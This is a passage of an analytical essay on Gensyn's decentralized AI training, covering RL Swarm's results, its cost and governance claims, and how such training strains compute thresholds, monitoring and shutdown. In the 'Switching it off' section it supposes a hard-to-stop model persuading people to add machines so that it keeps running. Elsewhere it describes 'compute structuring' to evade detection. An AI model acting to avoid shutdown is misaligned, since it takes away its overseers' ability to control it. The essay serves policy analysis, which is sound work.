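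Neither comparison is close. Folding@home didn't pay its volunteers. Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train models, so the network's size only shows how much investment a token can attract. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade. Brukhman's description of contributors "training frontier-scale models" is therefore wrong so far. A more modest version of the premise, that pooled machines can produce useful open models that trail the best ones, is plausible.

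### What RL Swarm trained

Gensyn has published research on training a single model across many machines. SkipPipe, as Gensyn describes it, schedules work among machines that hold different layers and lets some data skip some layers. NoLoCo is meant to avoid the step in which all machines combine their updates at once. In RL Swarm, the company's main public experiment, each participant instead kept a separate small model, and the machines exchanged answers rather than parameters.

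*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. A machine takes a batch of puzzles that software can mark, such as arithmetic or logic problems, and its model writes several answers to each. The machine shares some of these answers as plain text. It then selects a mix of its own and other machines' answers, scores them, and adjusts its model to make the better ones more likely.

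Text is quick to send, and the models don't have to be identical. But every participant trains a whole model, so each model has to fit on its participant's own hardware. Fielding told Wilser that the system was a "somewhat hacky demo".

In the main experiment, Amico and colleagues trained eight copies of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters for 2,000 rounds. Without sharing, the models earned a combined 562 points during training. When half of each model's training examples came from the others, the total was 1,093, or 94 percent more. When three quarters came from the others, the total was 946 and performance fluctuated, perhaps because good models were learning from bad answers.

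Some of the 94 percent gain may not come from sharing. If all of a model's answers to a puzzle are equally good, the model has nothing to learn from comparing them. The machines that shared could throw out such cases and choose better ones from the common pool, while the machines that worked alone had to use everything they produced. The total also counts points earned throughout training, so the finished models were not necessarily 94 percent better.

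Gensyn then tried the method with thousands of volunteers' machines. The same Qwen2.5 model did significantly better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds, but Qwen3, a newer and stronger model with 0.6 billion parameters, did about equally well either way. The volunteers' machines had chosen answers at random, and Amico and colleagues suggest that better selection might help stronger models.

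These small models are also the best explanation for the large numbers in Gensyn's publicity. In December 2025, Gensyn announced that its testnet had trained over 2 million AI models and had more than 165,000 users, or about 12 models per user. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* (2026) reports more than 230,000 "AI model trainings" for the testnet. Neither company defines what it counted. Binance published its lower number months later, so the two can't both be current totals of the same thing.

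The unit counted is most likely a copy of a small existing model, trained further on one machine. Gensyn's *RL Swarm (Paused)* gives a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as an example, and the later coding version of the swarm used one with 0.5 billion. According to Gensyn's *RL Swarm*, the project's code page, one person could run several nodes, each with its own identity. BlockAssist and CodeAssist, the testnet's smaller applications, may also have added to the count. The figures are evidence that many people took part, but not that the network could train a large model.

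### The promise of lower prices

The litepaper projected that an hour on a V100, an older Nvidia GPU, would cost $0.40 through Gensyn, 80 percent less than Amazon's standard price of $2. But Amazon charged only $0.90 for capacity it could take back at short notice. That is a fairer comparison, since Gensyn's volunteers can leave at any time, and it reduces the projected saving to 56 percent. The litepaper also put the cost of a single GPU in a data center at $0.40 an hour, so Gensyn was promising to sell computing at roughly the cost of the hardware.

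Gensyn expected to get this hardware from Ethereum miners, who earned $0.20 to $0.35 an hour and would lose that income when Ethereum stopped using mining. Ethereum stopped in September 2022, more than three years before Gensyn's main network opened.

Checking the work raises the price. In one of Gensyn's better test results, Verde needs about 3.3 times the computing of an ordinary run, which would raise $0.40 to $1.32. Splitting the job among eight machines with DiLoCo would multiply this by another 1.5, to $1.98, almost exactly Amazon's standard price. Replacing the second full run with random checks would lower the total to about $1.01, still slightly more than Amazon's interruptible service.

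These are rough calculations from 2022 prices, and Gensyn has no paid training market that could provide actual prices. Grieve told UKTN that in a decentralized network "there is no margin from an intermediary", but under the litepaper's plan, the foundation's treasury would receive a small percentage of every task fee.

### Who would control a neutral protocol

Gensyn compares its protocol to TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. Anyone can build on TCP/IP, and nobody can cancel someone else's right to use it.

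Existing training networks fall short of this. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that most still use one server to combine updates or one organization to assign and monitor the work, and that none had become fully decentralized. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage from Cloudflare, a commercial internet company. Gensyn controlled the judge that tested the models in its large RL Swarm trial.

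Tokens can also concentrate power. Guavy's *Gensyn Revolutionizes Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* lists the allocation as 40.4 percent to a community treasury, 29.6 percent to investors, 25 percent to the team, 3 percent to the public sale and 2 percent to testnet participants. Gensyn's sale announcement confirms the last two figures and says the token will be used for governance. If each token carried one vote and the treasury abstained, investors and the team would together hold about 92 percent of the votes. Under Gensyn's proposal for overturning AI rulings, slightly more than 5 percent of the votes could protect a wrong ruling, so either group could protect one without the other.

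The treasury isn't clearly independent of the company either. The litepaper put it under the Gensyn Foundation, run by an elected council whose first members would come largely from the company's core staff and early community. The council would become more decentralized "as time goes on". Own Your Mind, a website that scores projects on decentralization, gave Gensyn's governance 5 out of 20 before the token launched, because the company still made all the decisions about the protocol.

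Gensyn's defenders can point out that people are free to leave. RL Swarm's code is open source, and when the company stopped running official swarms, it told volunteers they could join community-owned ones. Amazon's customers, by contrast, can't copy Amazon's cloud and run it themselves. The freedom to leave is weaker for REE, which is partly proprietary.

A dispute at Bittensor, the blockchain network on which Covenant AI trained its model, shows how this can work in practice. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI left in April, weeks after publishing its results. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending the company's token payments and of effectively controlling a three-person body whose members were supposed to share power. Steeves didn't address the accusations directly but proposed new rules for owning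 projects on the network. Covenant AI had already released its model under an open license and said it would continue elsewhere. Holders of Bittensor's token saw its price fall 15 percent within two hours.

Some remedies don't require a protocol. Gensyn's essay quotes Joe Spisak of Meta on academics who have brilliant ideas but not enough compute to test them. A government could help them by buying computing time for universities. Someone would still have to decide which projects qualified, and the founders want a system in which nobody has that power.

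## What decentralized training means for compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on the hardware it needs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons it is more practical than overseeing data or algorithms. A large training run uses so much power that outsiders can detect it, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and lawmakers can measure compute in FLOPs. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier training run, and each of those buildings can have its power cut. Training on scattered machines with many unrelated owners would be harder to detect, restrict, measure and shut down.

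### The thresholds in law

Several governments have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a law imposes duties.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (rough guide) | Copyright policy, public summary of training data, documentation | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | The above, plus notification, safety testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
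| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports | Enacted in 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on large training runs | Issued October 2023, rescinded January 2025 |

The lower EU figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The higher one is in the Act itself, which presumes that a model above it is as capable as the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems this year, but enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The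 EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes. Violations of SB 53 can cost a developer up to $1 million, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

Covenant-72B, the largest of the decentralized runs compared earlier, used an estimated 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly five times the lower EU figure, so decentralized training has already produced a model that the EU would normally treat as general-purpose. It is about a twentieth of the higher figure, 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a run would pass the higher figure about a year after Covenant-72B.

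The EU test counts all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, wherever the machines are, so splitting up a training run doesn't change its total. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that an estimate within 30 percent is good enough. If a second trainer repeats the job only to check it, as in Gensyn's Verde, the extra compute probably wouldn't count because it adds nothing to the model's capabilities.

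### Whether anyone would notice

The threshold is little use if a government can't tell that a run is happening. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Kryś, Sharma and Egan, warns of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole. Training methods that need less communication make this more practical. Cloud companies might still detect it by comparing records, but they would need a way to share them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

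Existing monitoring works best when the people being monitored cooperate. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training in data centers with 95 percent accuracy. Its accuracy falls when the work is spread across providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Cloud billing records also don't cover home computers.

Two compute governance researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, told Transformer that fears about detection are overstated because even many small data centers would cost millions or billions of dollars, so few companies could build them and governments could track those companies' chip purchases. This argument applies well to distributed training, where one company links its own sites, but less well to machines that thousands of people already own. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, also quoted in the article, considers frontier training on ordinary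 computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. The largest internet-trained model in the article had 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B is seven times that size but still too far from the frontier to contradict Erdil. The article adds that reinforcement learning needs less communication than earlier stages of training, so detection could become harder as companies rely on it more.

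A permissionless run would be hard to keep secret because its organizers have to recruit strangers and tell them what to compute, and a blockchain makes the payments public. A government could learn about the run from the project's website but might still not know who owned the machines or where they were.

Ansari points out that EU rules, the rescinded US order and Britain's voluntary scheme all rely on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check. Self-reporting requires a developer who can be held to account.

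### A model trained by 500 strangers

Suppose 500 strangers on a permissionless network train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and someone posts it on a public website where Europeans can download it. The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark.

The European Commission (2025) gives a similar example. When a collaboration or consortium has a model developed by different people or organizations and releases it, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the group itself, which has to be assessed case by case. The guidelines don't discuss permissionless networks, so applying them to the 500 strangers is an inference.

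A team that designed a model, ran the project and released the result under its own name is very likely the provider. Covenant AI is in roughly this position with Covenant-72B. In Gensyn's 2022 design, a customer posts a job and pays strangers to do it, and that customer would be the provider after releasing the model. The Commission takes this view of a company that hires one outside developer, and the same should apply to a customer that hires 500.

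Gensyn probably wouldn't become a model's provider just by writing the protocol used to train it. The Commission doesn't treat a website that hosts someone else's model as its provider, and a protocol's developer has a similar defense. That defense would be much weaker if Gensyn chose what to train or put its name on the model.

The EU AI Act would be hard to enforce against a decentralized training project with no customer and no lead team. Suppose participants choose the design by token vote, software assigns the work, and an anonymous account uploads the model. The Commission could treat the group as the provider, but it would have trouble collecting a fine from 500 pseudonymous participants with no shared bank account. It would also be hard to treat any individual participant as the provider, since each did a small part of the work and perhaps none of them released the model. The Act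 may not even apply, because it covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Paying trainers in tokens makes the project look commercial, but that is debatable if the model is uploaded anonymously and for free.

If nobody could find a model's developer, the European Commission would probably look for the first identifiable company to build the model into a product sold in Europe. It already treats such a company as the provider if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. Extending the rule to this case would be a new step. The Commission's *General FAQ* says its guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

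Even a willing provider would struggle to comply. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The Act assumes that developers know this early because they allocate compute before training starts, but the compute on an open network depends on who joins. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft, which would be hard when the infrastructure is computers belonging to 500 strangers. Releasing the model as open source doesn't remove these duties once the model is classed as a systemic risk.

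The provider could argue that the model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones. That would be a strong argument today, because Covenant-72B only roughly matched a 2023 model. But someone would have to come forward to make it, and the duties would apply until the Commission agreed.

### Switching it off

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) argues that the most significant long-term risk of this kind of training is the difficulty of turning a model off. Long works at Pluralis, which builds decentralized training systems. A company can stop a model by turning off its servers, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. To stop it, the participants would have to leave at about the same time and give up whatever the model was earning them. Those earnings would also attract replacements.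 In the worst case, the model itself could persuade people to add more machines.

How a network checks its work affects how hard it is to stop. If it checks only some updates, outsiders could spend heavily to ruin a dangerous run by contributing bad updates. Long expects near-perfect checking with little overhead to make this ineffective, which might leave physical measures such as disrupting communications. Gensyn is trying to develop that kind of checking, which would better protect buyers from cheats but also remove one way for governments to stop a run.

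Long still argues that decentralized training reduces risk overall, for three main reasons. Outsiders can inspect the data and methods, shared ownership weakens the race between companies, and nobody can take the finished model out of the network and strip its safeguards. The first reason is the strongest, and Gensyn's fully published open-1b illustrates it. The second is less convincing, since Covenant AI, Macrocosmos and Pluralis already compete with one another. The third holds only if no participant can ever obtain the whole model, but anyone can download Covenant-72B and open-1b.

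A model can be hard to shut down once people can download it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue that governments keep some control, because serving such a model to many people takes specialized chips in data centers. Barnett (2026) is less reassured in *The Closing Window*, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may run on a cluster of only a few. Control over data centers would help against a harmful service with millions of users, but much less against one person who needs a single copy.

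RL Swarm was a small and harmless case of the no-off problem, since volunteers could still join community-owned swarms after Gensyn paused its own.

### Whether compute still sets the limit

Training over slow connections lets the chips be farther apart, but it still requires chips, and usually more of them. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralized projects invent. For these reasons, Kryś, Sharma and Egan expect the biggest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

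Long expects token payments to attract far more compute than any company has. The evidence is Bitcoin mining, which used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts, about one-seventieth as much. But Bitcoin's machines can't train models, and the gap in power is narrowing. Transformer reports that experts expect frontier training runs to need 5 gigawatts by 2030, about 30% of Bitcoin's 2022 average.

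Better training methods are a bigger threat to compute thresholds, whether or not training is decentralized. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. After about two years and nine months at the slowest rate, or about nine months at the fastest, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take only as much compute as Covenant-72B did. Decentralized projects could then train a model of that ability without getting any larger.

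The policy writer Dean Ball thought compute thresholds were a poor long-term tool even before considering decentralized training. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball argues that a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as compute gets cheaper. Raising the threshold creates another problem, because smaller models keep catching up with older, larger ones. Ball's example is that models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. Ball considers training on millions of home computers unlikely, but expects steady progress on linking data centers because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it.

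### What decentralized training could offer

Kryś, Sharma and Egan take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall. They think cheap, collectively owned models could keep individuals and smaller countries from losing power to a few AI companies. They also think decentralized methods could make private data, such as conversations, car sensor readings and security footage, available for training. A model could learn from this data where it is stored, so countries could cooperate on a model without sending their citizens' data abroad.

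Gensyn's founders started from an interest in data privacy, but Verde's checks require sharing the training data with at least two trainers. Someone who won't send medical records to an AI company is unlikely to send them to two strangers. A private version would need another kind of check, such as a cryptographic proof of training.

The argument about power is stronger, though it depends on who ends up controlling the network. Kryś, Sharma and Egan suggest judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do. If its models stay well behind the frontier and society can build defenses in time, governments may not need to intervene.

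### How much control governments want

Much of the disagreement about urgency comes from people having different policies in mind. The EU and California mainly want known companies to test their models and report problems. Missing a few hobby projects wouldn't defeat that purpose, and Heim and Pilz's reply is convincing for policies of this kind.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers what governments would need if they ever decided to halt dangerous AI development. They would ban training above a threshold, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and check that rival countries did the same. A single undetected training run could defeat this policy. Barnett therefore lists advances in distributed training among the changes that could close governments' "window" for acting, and expects them to be hard to reverse. The proposed regime would restrict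 research on distributed training, presumably including much of Gensyn's published work.

Rahman concludes that developers could evade thresholds on their own, and recommends tracking chips and registering computing clusters as well.

Hardware could help with tracking, but not soon. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in earnest in 2026, the meters would become common between about 2031 and 2034.

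Ball would rather have governments prepare for AI they can't control, and fears that strict limits would push development underground, much as the war on drugs did with drugs. Kryś, Sharma and Egan also want more research on society's ability to cope. But governments can prepare and still track chips, which are easier to track before they are sold than after.

### Where a state could act on Gensyn's network

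Gensyn has no open market for training today, so governments have none to stop. If the company built one, governments could still apply pressure at several points.

| Point of control | What a state could do | What it might not reach | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gensyn, the company | Order it to stop hosting training or supplying software | Community copies of the open-source code | Inference |
| Gensyn Foundation | Freeze its funds or stop it from paying for certain projects | Projects with other funding | Inference |
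| The rollup's operators | Order them to refuse certain transactions | The training itself, which happens off the blockchain | Inference |
| Token exchanges | Make them stop trading AIGENSYN | Volunteers and private trades | Inference |
| Cloud companies | Require them to share data on large customers | Privately owned machines | Transformer; use against Gensyn is inference |
| Chip sales | Track chips and limit direct sales to small buyers | Chips already sold | Barnett; use against Gensyn is inference |
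| The EU market | Restrict access to the finished model | Copies people already have | Stan; use against Gensyn is inference |

The company is the most obvious place for a state to start, because it is easy to find and runs servers that some of its software depends on. Pressure on exchanges would work less directly, by making the token harder to sell, which would give trainers less reason to join and less to lose by cheating.

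These measures would be less effective if Gensyn became as decentralized as its founders intended. Chip sales would still be a strong point of control, because only a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Barnett suggests giving small users remote access to cloud computers instead of selling them chips. Many researchers might accept that, but a permissionless network would lose much of its future hardware, and its users would again depend on companies that can refuse them.
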